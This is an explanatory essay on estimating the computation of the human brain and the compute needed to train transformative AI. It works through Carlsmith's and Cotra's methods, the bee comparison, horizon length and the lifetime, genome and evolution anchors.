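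But the brain need not do arithmetic this way, and some computations erase nothing. If an operation's inputs can be recovered from its outputs, no information is lost, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for it. For example, anyone who has the two prime factors of a large number can multiply them to get the number back, so in principle a machine could find the factors without erasing a single bit. Yet mathematicians needed about 900 years of processor time, spread over many processors, to factor one 240-digit number. A brain with efficient reversible machinery could stay under the limit on erasures and still do things that take a computer far more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* treats Landauer's limit as a reliable upper bound on the brain's information processing, but the bound holds only if that processing is irreversible.

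The limit gives a bound on FLOP/s only if each useful step in the brain uses at least as much energy as erasing one bit, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce that step.

There is good evidence for the assumption about energy. A typical spike in the cortex conveys roughly one bit but uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases about 36 times that minimum. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP per second. Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten of them to do anything as useful as a FLOP, which would limit the requirement to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A V100 processor uses about a billion times the minimum for each FLOP. Reversible computers would use less than the minimum. Engineers who work on them think they need far more precise devices than anyone can now make, whereas the brain is warm,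 noisy and made of large parts.

The physicists Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan gave Carlsmith more reasons to expect a lot of erasure. Riedel pointed out that the senses discard most of what they receive. Trillions of photons enter the eye, and from them the brain has to extract an answer such as whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right. Kaplan expected about one erasure per operation in any computing system, because it is hard to do much with a bit before erasing it.

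In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computing, says that slow processes, such as those in learning, might use so little energy per step that an energy-based estimate could miss them. He knows of no evidence for or against their importance but thinks it reasonable to assume their effect is small. The physicist David Wolpert expects Landauer's limit to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, although he says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that researchers are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes. Cells can also be very efficient, and by one estimate the machinery that assembles proteins uses only about ten times the minimum energy per step.

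The assumption that one FLOP is enough for each step has less support. A chemical reaction may use only one molecule of ATP but take thousands of FLOP to simulate. Carlsmith thinks one FLOP is plausibly enough because a machine only has to reproduce what the step contributes to the task, and he assumes most of the chemistry contributes nothing. He makes the same assumption about the details of neurons, so the energy argument is less independent of the synapse count than it looks.

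Carlsmith gives three reasons for assigning less than 10% probability to a requirement above 10^21 FLOP/s. Several experts were confident about assumptions like these, he finds the assumptions plausible, and most of the other methods give lower numbers. He doesn't claim that Landauer's principle proves this bound, and he finds evidence about the energy used by spikes and ATP more persuasive. The argument gets stronger the further the brain's energy use is above the physical minimum. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a later essay on an internet forum, rejects another writer's analysis of how close the brain is to that minimum. If the essay is right, the brain's actual computation is well below the limit.

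### Communication

A computer that can't move data quickly enough leaves its processors idle, so the speed at which the brain moves information may indicate how much it computes. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, compares the brain with supercomputers on traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the TEPS test, a computer builds a large network and searches it by following links from point to point. In the brain, a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link. Sequoia, the best supercomputer at the time, scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. The estimate for the brain was 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, which is between about equal to Sequoia and about thirty times as fast.

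To get from TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight leading supercomputers and found that they averaged 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. The conversion is then:

- FLOP/s per TEPS: 10^12 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) = about 590
- Low end: 0.18 × 10^14 × 590 = about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- High end: 6.4 × 10^14 × 590 = about 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith gives the result as 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. Using the median of the eight machines, 1.9 billion, instead of the mean gives the slightly lower top figure.

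The conversion from TEPS to FLOP/s is the weak step. The TEPS figure is derived from the synapse count, so multiplying it by 590 amounts to assuming 590 FLOP for every spike that reaches a synapse. Carlsmith's range is 1 to 100 FLOP, based on what a synapse seems to do, whereas 590 reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in eight supercomputers. That balance changes as designs change and depends on what customers want to calculate, while evolution worked with different materials and on different problems.

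Another comparison shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of machine. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second within the chip and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips. If a machine that communicates better is probably at least as good at arithmetic, the brain probably does no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

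Comparing memory instead gives a higher estimate. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, and matching that would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The same reasoning therefore gives answers more than a thousand times apart, depending on which resource one compares. Carlsmith puts little weight on any of these figures, though he thinks further work on communication could be informative.

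### How the methods compare

| Method | FLOP/s for the brain | How independent it is of the synapse count |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses, firing and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 | |
| Retina, edge and movement detection | 10^12 to 10^15 | Mostly independent, though one way of scaling up uses the number of synapses |
| Retina, networks that predict spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 | As above, and scaled up in the same way as the other retina estimate |
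| Visual cortex, image classifiers | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Independent in principle, but two of the main inputs are guesses |
| Drexler's speech and translation systems | 10^12 to 10^13 | Independent in principle, with the same difficulty about shares of the brain |
| Landauer's limit | at most 7 × 10^21 | Independent as a limit on erasures, but not as a limit on FLOP/s |
| One molecule of ATP per FLOP | at most about 10^20 | Independent on energy, but assumes that each step is simple to reproduce |
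| TEPS, converted to FLOP/s | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Not independent, since it uses the same synapses and firing rates |
| Communication compared with a V100 | at most 10^14 | Partly independent, since it also uses firing rates |

Most of the ranges overlap between 10^13 and 10^17, but the overlap is weaker evidence than nine independent measurements would be. Several rows share inputs. Others depend on numbers chosen with little evidence, and a person who already knows the synapse range may choose numbers that produce a similar result. The retina gives the most useful check, because Moravec's figure doesn't depend on assumptions about synapses. The two retina estimates also differ more than any other pair based on the same part of the brain, and deciding between them would require a model that performs all the retina's functions with as little computation as possible.

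After weighing all the methods, Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough. He gives more detailed probabilities only for the minimum that his brain-like model, which represents every neuron and synapse, would need:

| FLOP/s needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | about 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% |
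| Above 10^21 | about 5% |

These add up to 45% for 10^15 or less, so the median for this model is slightly above 10^15. That is compatible with his belief that 10^15 is probably enough for the tasks, because a program that doesn't have to represent every neuron and synapse may need less computation. He calls all these figures rough personal judgements about unsettled science and says they kept shifting even in the last stages of his work.

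## From a brain estimate of 10^15 to a machine threshold of 10^16

Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is an amount that would probably be enough for someone who already had the right program. Cotra needed a figure for a model that people would still have to find by training, using the methods of 2020 and perhaps two to five years of work. She started from a simple version of the synapse count, in which each of about 10^15 synapses takes roughly one FLOP per second. As she explained to Filan, she then made two adjustments:

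1. A transformative model doesn't have to be quite as powerful as a brain or do as many things. This might save a factor of ten, which gives 10^14.
2. Things that people design tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than things that evolved. Multiplying by 100 gives 10^16.

The tenfold margin is therefore the net result of a larger upward adjustment and a smaller downward one. Both are judgements, and an error in either changes the threshold by the same factor. If a transformative model had to match a brain in full, for example, only the second step would apply, and the threshold would be 10^17.

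The figure of 10^16 is the centre of a wide probability distribution. Cotra allows about three orders of magnitude either way for how much larger or smaller than the brain a transformative model might be, and the brain estimate itself is uncertain by about two. If the two errors are independent and the ranges express similar confidence, the combined uncertainty is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 orders of magnitude either way. This gives a range of roughly 3 × 10^12 to 4 × 10^19 FLOP per subjective second.

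Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about how machines compare with brains. Knowing the brain's figure exactly would narrow the range only from 3.6 orders of magnitude either way to 3. The evidence about dendrites, learning and energy use bears only on the brain's figure, and there is much less evidence about the comparison.

### The subjective second in use

A neural network works in forward passes, each of which takes an input through the whole network once and produces an output. Cotra points out that a network does a fixed amount of computation per pass but can run at different numbers of passes per second. So for her threshold, which is in FLOP per subjective second, she assumes that the model runs at human speed.

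She estimates that a model would need to run between 0.1 and 10 passes per second to match human speed. People read about four words a second, speak about two and a half and type slightly more than one. If each pass handles one token, which is a word or part of a word, a language model needs a few passes per second to keep up. Reaction times lead to a similar estimate. Most people take about 250 milliseconds to react and fighter pilots closer to 100, so a model that chooses one action per pass would need four to ten passes per second to match them.

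Some figures from *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* show the difference that the unit makes. They describe language models from the time when the H100 was Nvidia's newest AI processor. One pass took 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP, and a model produced about 50 tokens per second in sequence, since each token depends on the ones before it. Counting one token as one word, and four words as one subjective second:

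- Computation per second by the clock: 50 × 10^11 to 50 × 10^12, or 5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s
- Computation per subjective second: 4 × 10^11 to 4 × 10^12 FLOP

The first figure is about twelve times the second figure because the model processes about twelve subjective seconds of text per real second. Only the second figure is comparable with Cotra's 10^16. Using the first would make the model look closer to the threshold simply because it runs fast.

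A processor's rating can similarly overstate how fast it runs a single copy of a model. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, enough arithmetic for 1,000 to 10,000 of these tokens per second. A single conversation gets only about 50 per second, and the processor uses the rest of its capacity for other conversations. Adding FLOP/s therefore tends to let more copies of a model run at once rather than make one copy think faster. A computer with 10^17 FLOP/s could run ten copies of Cotra's central model at human speed, but it could run one copy at ten times human speed only if the passes could follow one another quickly enough.

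The unit is slightly imprecise, since a subjective second of typing contains about a quarter as many words as one of reading, but a factor of four is small compared with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

### Cameras, eyes and solar panels

The upward adjustment comes from comparing human technology with its natural counterparts, which Christiano briefly investigated for Cotra. Cotra reports that human artefacts tend to use energy one to three orders of magnitude less efficiently than their counterparts in nature, and cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture. She thinks the computation needed to run a model is more like an artefact's energy consumption, since both are ongoing, and the computation needed to train it is more like the manufacturing cost. The middle of the energy range is two orders of magnitude, which matches her second step.

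One of her examples is the eye. She told Filan that eyes have many more megapixels than cameras, if one translates sharpness of vision into pixels, and that they are smaller and take far fewer calories to make. Filan found it odd that an undirected process would beat intelligent designers. Cotra replied that a tiny fraction of humanity had worked on cameras for about a hundred years, whereas evolution had billions of years, and that cameras are catching up.

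Her other example is less clear, because solar panels convert sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but cost far more to manufacture. Cotra acknowledges that the result depends on which quantity one compares. Someone who compared only conversion efficiency would have no reason to add a margin.

Another difficulty is that the threshold should count only the FLOP a task takes, whereas the energy a machine uses also depends on the energy per FLOP. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the brain and the H100 at about 10^15 FLOP/s each, but the brain uses 20 watts and the H100 uses 700, so the chip uses 35 times as much energy per FLOP. If an AI system used 100 times as much energy as a brain on the same task, the chip would account for a factor of 35, and the program would need only about three times as many FLOP. After Cotra's tenfold reduction for a less capable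 model, the threshold would be about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, below the brain estimate.

This calculation shows that Cotra's comparison with energy only loosely constrains the answer. It doesn't refute her, because she uses energy only as an analogy for running costs. Eyes and leaves are also poor stand-ins for thinking in general, because the advantage varies so much from task to task.

### Bees and image classifiers

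A more direct test is to find an animal and a machine that do the same thing and compare how much computation each uses. Cotra argued that computer vision models were about as capable as bees on visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. If that held for other abilities, a machine would need about as much computation as a brain, and the threshold would need no margin above the brain estimate.

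Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, examined this claim in *how does bee learning compare with machine learning*, posted under the name guicost. Shor looked for a task that both bees and machines had attempted and chose few-shot image classification, which requires recognising a category from one or a few examples.

The bee results came from an experiment Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture, such as a landscape or a star-shaped flower, and then chose among four pictures, one of which led to sugar water. During three days of training, in which each bee earned about 80 rewards, the correct picture was always identical to the sample. In the main test, the correct picture only belonged to the same category as the sample. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing, even though they probably saw each picture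 at a resolution of only 20 by 20 pixels.

For the machine, Shor used a neural network that Lee and colleagues described in 2019. It chose among five categories of small images, with one example of each, and was right 72.8% of the time. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five options. The comparison of computation went as follows:

1. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. With the middle of Carlsmith's ranges, the synapses take 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s and the decisions about when to fire take 10^10.
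2. About a third of the brain, the mushroom bodies, handles most of the relevant vision and learning. That part takes about 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s.
3. A bee spends perhaps five seconds on the choice, so one classification takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP.
4. The network takes about 2 × 10^7 FLOP to process an image.

On these figures, the machine performs the task with a thousandth of the bee's computation. Shor applied the same ratio to the human brain's 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s and got a threshold of 10^10 to 10^14. Shor calls the gap between this and Cotra's 10^16 fairly small compared with the uncertainties. That is generous, since the middle of Shor's range is four orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure, more than the three she allows for the comparison between model and brain.

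The factor of a thousand depends on uncertain assumptions, though. Cotra's rule of one FLOP per synapse per second would give the whole bee brain 10^9 FLOP/s, which reduces the ratio to about 80. The five seconds is a guess, and a bee that recognised the picture in half a second would use a tenth as much computation. Counting all of the mushroom bodies' computation toward one task also seems too much. Carlsmith's guesses for the share of the human visual cortex that classifies images, which Shor quotes, run from 0.3% to 10%. Applied to the mushroom bodies, they would cut a ratio of a thousand to between 3 and 100. Two or three of these changes together would make the bee and the machine roughly equal, as Cotra had claimed.

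Shor agrees that the comparison favours the machine. Lee and colleagues trained their network to classify images, whereas the bees learned to match identical pictures and then matched by category without further instruction. A reader who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter* added that bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, and that a bee may recognise the right picture but want to go somewhere else. This reader guessed that the result was biased by a factor of about 50. Correcting for that, a transformative model would need a twentieth of the brain's computation, or 5 × 10^13.

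Bees also learned from far fewer examples than machines usually need. A specialised network may need less computation to run because its developers trained it extensively beforehand. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. In 2020 she knew of no model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as people do, so she had no machine to compare with an animal on the ability she considered most important. She guessed that such a model would need at least a tenth of the computation of a mouse brain, and that none existed largely because of the cost of training.

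She also considered it quite unlikely that a transformative model would run on only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, because human designs would then have to be much more efficient than evolved brains, and she saw no sign of this in other technologies. But her argument relied on comparisons with those technologies, while the bee results come from machine learning itself. These results are narrow, but they make it hard to believe that every machine ability needs a hundred times more computation than its biological counterpart.

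### Zero, tenfold or a hundredfold

This evidence doesn't point to a factor of ten in particular. Subtracting Cotra's one order of magnitude for a less capable model from Christiano's one to three leaves a margin of zero to two orders of magnitude, which puts the threshold between 10^15 and 10^17. Cotra's adjustment is itself a guess. The bee comparison suggests a lower threshold, but only for a narrow skill.

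Whether to add a margin also depends on the source of the brain estimate. Cotra's estimate counts events at synapses, so it doesn't account for inefficient engineering, and adding a margin makes sense. Estimates scaled up from an image classifier or a translation system already include any computation the machine's designers wasted, so multiplying them by ten would count the inefficiency twice.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* rejects any upward margin and treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound. The existence proof supports this bound for someone who could copy the brain's method, but supports it less well for the first system that developers manage to build, which may use computation less efficiently. The essay anticipates the objection that the earliest human-level systems will only just work on the world's biggest computers, and that these systems are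 the ones that matter. Much of the disagreement over the margin is about whether the forecast concerns the first system built or one that copies the brain's method.

Opinions vary widely in both directions. The same essay discusses Yudkowsky's claim that a human-level machine running at human speed needs ridiculously little computation, and a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that is orders of magnitude higher than its own figure.

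Two recent works also start from 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), which simulates the economic effects of AI automation, raises this by one to two orders of magnitude and arrives at 10^24 FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A January 2026 paper on digital minds uses 10^15 unchanged.

| Source | Multiple of the brain estimate | FLOP/s at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Shor, bee ratio applied directly | 1/1,000 | 10^12 |
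| *Alignment Newsletter* reader, bee ratio corrected | 1/20 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Digital minds paper, 2026 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10 | 10^16 |
| GATE, 2025 | about 30 | 3 × 10^16 |

Shor's work also shows roughly how much the choice affects a forecast. Using the lower threshold in Cotra's model, with her other assumptions unchanged, moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035, though Shor thought the evidence justified moving it only to 2045. The threshold was four orders of magnitude lower, so the date moved by nearly four years for each factor of ten. If the effect is about even across the range, removing Cotra's tenfold margin would make her median about four years earlier, and raising the margin to a hundredfold would make it about four years later.

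## From the cost of running a system to the cost of training it

Shor's lower threshold moved the forecast date only because it reduced the estimated cost of training. By Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed to run a transformative model, the Fugaku supercomputer could already have run about 40 copies at human speed in 2020. But no one had such a model, so the date depends on the cost of training one.

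### The training formula

Cotra estimates training computation as:

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the model's run-time computation in FLOP per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. It is roughly how long the model has to run before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse at its task.
- P is the number of parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts.
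- K and α describe how much data a model of a given size needs. Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, based on existing models.

The number of data points is K × P^α. Multiplying it by H gives the subjective time the model must train for, and multiplying that by F gives the total FLOP.

To get P from F, Cotra looked at how existing networks use their parameters. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. At 0.1 to 10 passes per second, that is 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F = 10^16 has between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Models with fewer parameters need less data, so developers have a reason to keep the number low. Cotra therefore assumes about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, or 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain.

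With these values, the calculation for a short and a long horizon is:

1. (3 × 10^14)^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10^11. Multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or about two per parameter.
2. With a short horizon of 32 subjective seconds, training takes 10^16 × 32 × 6.5 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^32 FLOP.
3. With a long horizon of one subjective year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, it takes 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^38 FLOP.

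Cotra's own medians for short and long horizons are about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. The long-horizon result is within a factor of two of hers, but the short-horizon result, 2 × 10^32 FLOP, is 20 times higher. She combined probability distributions for the inputs instead of multiplying their central values, which may explain the difference. At full speed, Fugaku would take about 16 million years to perform 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

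### How errors in the threshold grow

If a model's parameter count P changes in proportion to F, its computation per subjective second, then cutting F tenfold also cuts the number of data points needed by a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6.3. Training then takes about 63 times less computation. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans four orders of magnitude, so the training estimate spans 7.2.

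Later evidence suggests that the effect is larger still. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper on a language model called Chinchilla, found that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters. This makes α equal to 1, so a tenfold cut in F cuts training computation a hundredfold. In a comment on nostalgebraist's (2022) link to the paper, Jacob Hilton calculated that a transformative model 100,000 times larger than the models of the time would need ten times more computation to train than Cotra's exponent implies.

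The link between F and P is only a convention of current designs, though. Mixture-of-experts models, such as Google's GShard, use a small fraction of their parameters in each pass. Developers could cut F this way without reducing P, and the saving in training would then be closer to tenfold.

### Horizon length

Cotra considers H her biggest source of uncertainty. She thinks H could plausibly be anything from one subjective second to several subjective years, and the training estimate rises in direct proportion to H. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, gives two extreme examples. Someone balancing a pole on their hand gets feedback in less than a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a decision was good.

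Cotra splits the possibilities into short horizons of up to 17 minutes, medium horizons of up to 1.7 weeks, and long horizons of up to 32 years. The medians are 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year. (Her text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, but a median of a year fits only if it starts at 1.7 weeks.)

Much useful work has a short horizon. To automate customer service, for example, developers could train a model on general text, then on transcripts of calls, and then on customers' ratings. A call lasts a few minutes, and for much of what the model has to learn, such as writing idiomatic English, it gets feedback at almost every word.

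The case for a long horizon rests on how slowly machines learn. Professional players of the video game StarCraft train for a few years, but DeepMind's AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 read for about 3,000. Cotra requires a transformative model to learn as efficiently as a human, and she doubts that researchers will soon write a training algorithm that efficient by hand. Instead, training would have to find a model that has a better way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. To tell which of two similar models is better at learning a trade over several months, someone may have to watch both learn for that long. Evolution was under a similar constraint, with generations that lasted months or years.

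Developers may be able to avoid most of this. A teacher can reward a child for doing homework without waiting to see how the child's career turns out, and people can likewise rate a model's immediate actions by their likely long-term results. A model could also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long arguments. Long-horizon skills may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program reached a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

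A few long examples can dominate the average. If 1% of the data points each take a subjective year, the average is at least 3.65 days, however short the others are. Cotra also considers a pattern in which each horizon is ten times longer than the last and takes a fixed share of the data left over from the shorter ones. Over horizons from one second to 32 years, the average is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

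She applies the formula to a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. With a horizon of one hour, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters, training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 price. (Her printed formula has 10^11 parameters, which would give a higher figure.) Nobody had built such a model by 2020, possibly because of the cost, or possibly because existing training methods could never produce one.

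Experiments support only part of the formula. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* studied reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, and found that training computation still rose as a power of model size, with a similar exponent. But the number of samples was the sum of two parts, one proportional to the horizon and one that depended only on the task. Multiplying everything by H therefore overstates the computation needed, although the study did not cover tasks with rare rewards, which may need more.

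*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that nobody can use horizon length in practice to estimate the training computation for transformative AI. Measuring it takes careful experiments, which even leading laboratories have got wrong, and guessing it from the nature of a task probably gives too high a figure, because developers can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones. They do this when they train a language model to predict the next word and then adjust it with human ratings. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, partly because short-horizon training seemed more likely to be enough.

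Horizon length, H, describes the feedback a model gets during training. It differs from the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, treats the two as comparable and rules out her short horizons because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds. But a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word may still be able to do a task that takes hours, which would be evidence that a short H may be enough.

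### A lifetime of learning

The brain also learns, which suggests a simpler way to estimate the computation needed for training. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a newborn to peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time, which the Fugaku supercomputer could do in about a month. Cotra calls this estimate the lifetime anchor.

She doesn't think 10^24 FLOP would be enough for a machine, and multiplies it by about 1,000, to 10^27, for several reasons. Existing models have already trained on between 100 and 10,000 lifetimes of data without becoming transformative. Training also resembles manufacturing, where human technology lags further behind nature than it does in energy use. Babies may also be born with some understanding of faces, grammar or how objects behave, which a machine would have to learn. She describes the factor of 1,000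 as somewhat arbitrary.

Cotra's second adjustment is economic. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Cotra argues that if a little more computation could produce a transformative model, some company would already have paid for it. She therefore rules out anything below 10^23 FLOP and gives reduced probability to anything below 10^27, which raises the lifetime anchor's median to 10^28. Later evidence counts against the unadjusted anchor. According to Epoch AI, Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than a lifetime of brain computation, and it did not transform the economy.

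Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes the lifetime figure more seriously in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. Karnofsky estimated that the same ratio for AI might be "several hundred million". The short-horizon example above gives about 650 million, since running the model for a year takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP and training it takes 2 × 10^32. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference, except that brains and current AI systems use different learning algorithms.

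If someone found an algorithm that learns as a brain does, the ratio for machines might also be about 20. Byrnes puts the brain's computation at no more than 10^14 FLOP/s, and twenty years at that rate is 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A thousand of the gaming processors he considers, each capable of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could do that in nine days if they divided the work perfectly. He also has an answer to Cotra's economic argument. He thinks AI that can do original science requires important new ideas, so companies could have had enough computation all along without knowing how to use it.

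### The newborn's head start

The lifetime anchor counts computation from birth, but a newborn's brain is already the product of evolution, so the anchor may cover only the equivalent of the last stage of a model's training. Byrnes largely rejects the idea that evolution did most of the learning. He accepts that evolution tuned the brain's architecture and the settings of its learning algorithm, but thinks a small team of programmers could find adequate values by trial and error.

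The size of the genome gives him some support. It holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10^9 bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses. That is at most about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, which is too little for evolution to have set the strength of each synapse separately. Evolution can only have supplied general rules for wiring and learning, and the rest has to come from experience.

But a short set of instructions may still be hard to find. A 20-character password takes up almost no memory, yet guessing it could take longer than the age of the universe. The genome's size limits how much information evolution could pass on to a newborn, but we can infer little from it about how many failures it took to produce the genome.

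Cotra includes an intermediate hypothesis, the genome anchor, in which a model still runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but training has to set only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. With horizons of 1 to 32 years, the median estimate for training is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. She is sceptical, partly because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size determined how much computation training needs, training a mouse-sized model to learn video games quickly would have cost only a few million dollars in 2020, but researchers who had tried to build such models had not succeeded.

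Another explanation for the brain's low ratio is that animals can't easily get more data. A company can train a model on twice as much text, but to double its data an animal would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* infers that brains may be much larger than they would need to be if more data were easy to get, and that a smaller artificial network with more data could match them. If so, both 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and a single lifetime of training are the wrong targets, since a machine could run on less computation and learn from more experience. Byrnes doubts that this is the main explanation, partly because people's skills level off with practice.

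### The whole of evolution

At the other extreme, Cotra counts the computation in every nervous system since the first animals with neurons:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals alive at a time × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. The seven billion or more people alive today together perform about as many FLOP/s as all the nematodes. But for most of evolutionary history there were no people and probably about as many tiny animals as there are now.

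The result is 17 orders of magnitude higher than the lifetime figure. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports an estimate by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that computers would need more than a century of Moore's law to match evolution. If computing power doubles every two years, getting from AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP to 10^41 takes 60 doublings, or 120 years.

Cotra uses 10^41 mainly as a cautious upper figure, and gives about a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough. Engineers can improve on evolution in some obvious ways, because animal populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need and survival often depended on luck. AlphaStar's training took less computation than evolution performed in one second, yet it learned to play StarCraft. This is good evidence that training can be more efficient than evolution for particular skills, but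 weaker evidence about the general ability to learn, which AlphaStar lacked and Cotra considers most important.

The figure also leaves out the environment in which the animals lived. A program that reran evolution would have to simulate one too, so Nuño Sempere objects in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* to using the figure as an upper bound. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of the extra computation. Sempere's start at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible beside 10^41, while simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would bring the total to 10^60. As with neurons, the answer depends on how much detail matters, and no one knows how detailed an environment has to be for intelligence to evolve in it.

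Ahuja and Schmidt propose their own upper limit, which does not require simulating anything. They convert the energy the Earth received from the Sun into FLOP at the rate a human body achieves, which gives 2 × 10^40. This is close to Cotra's figure, but it is useful only if no important natural process would take more FLOP per joule to reproduce than the body does.

### Why evolution's success is weak evidence

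Even a perfect count of evolution's computation on Earth might be a poor guide to how much such a search usually takes, because of a selection effect. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. This would be true whether evolution produces intelligent life on nearly every suitable planet or on one in a trillion, so its success on Earth is little evidence of how hard the search was. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that some authors ignore this effect when they argue that clever engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because a blind process did.

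If only one suitable planet in a million produces human-level intelligence, a programmer rerunning evolution from the start would need a million attempts on average. At 10^41 FLOP each, these would take 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by Ege Erdil that selection effects could raise the anchor by up to a factor of a million. In principle the factor could be much larger, because we have no other planet on which to check how often intelligence evolves.

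Other animals provide some evidence that the selection effect doesn't remove. Human observers could exist even if octopuses had never become intelligent, so they weren't bound to find that octopuses had. Octopuses, crows and elephants all share a simple, flatworm-like ancestor with people. In a set of slides, Shulman draws three possible conclusions. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once animals have nervous systems. Or the last step, from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee to that of a person, may be the hard one. Or the shared ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, and observers may arise only on planets where such an ancestor happened to appear. The evidence therefore makes it less likely that every stage was hard, but one or two still could have been.

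The selection effect does not weaken the case that some finite computation is enough to run a human-level mind, because people can examine the brain that evolution produced. It also does not change the lifetime anchor's count. Luck may have played a part in the evolution of a brain that can learn so much in one childhood, but billions of newborns have grown into capable adults, so there is no need to assume that a normal childhood depends on luck.

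### From training estimates to a date

Cotra assigns each hypothesis a probability and combines them:

| Hypothesis | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after both adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

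She acknowledges that the weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. Epoch AI's *Direct approach* criticises the method as highly complex, with many free variables and a very broad range of results. But the extremes largely cancel out, and according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis barely changes the forecast.

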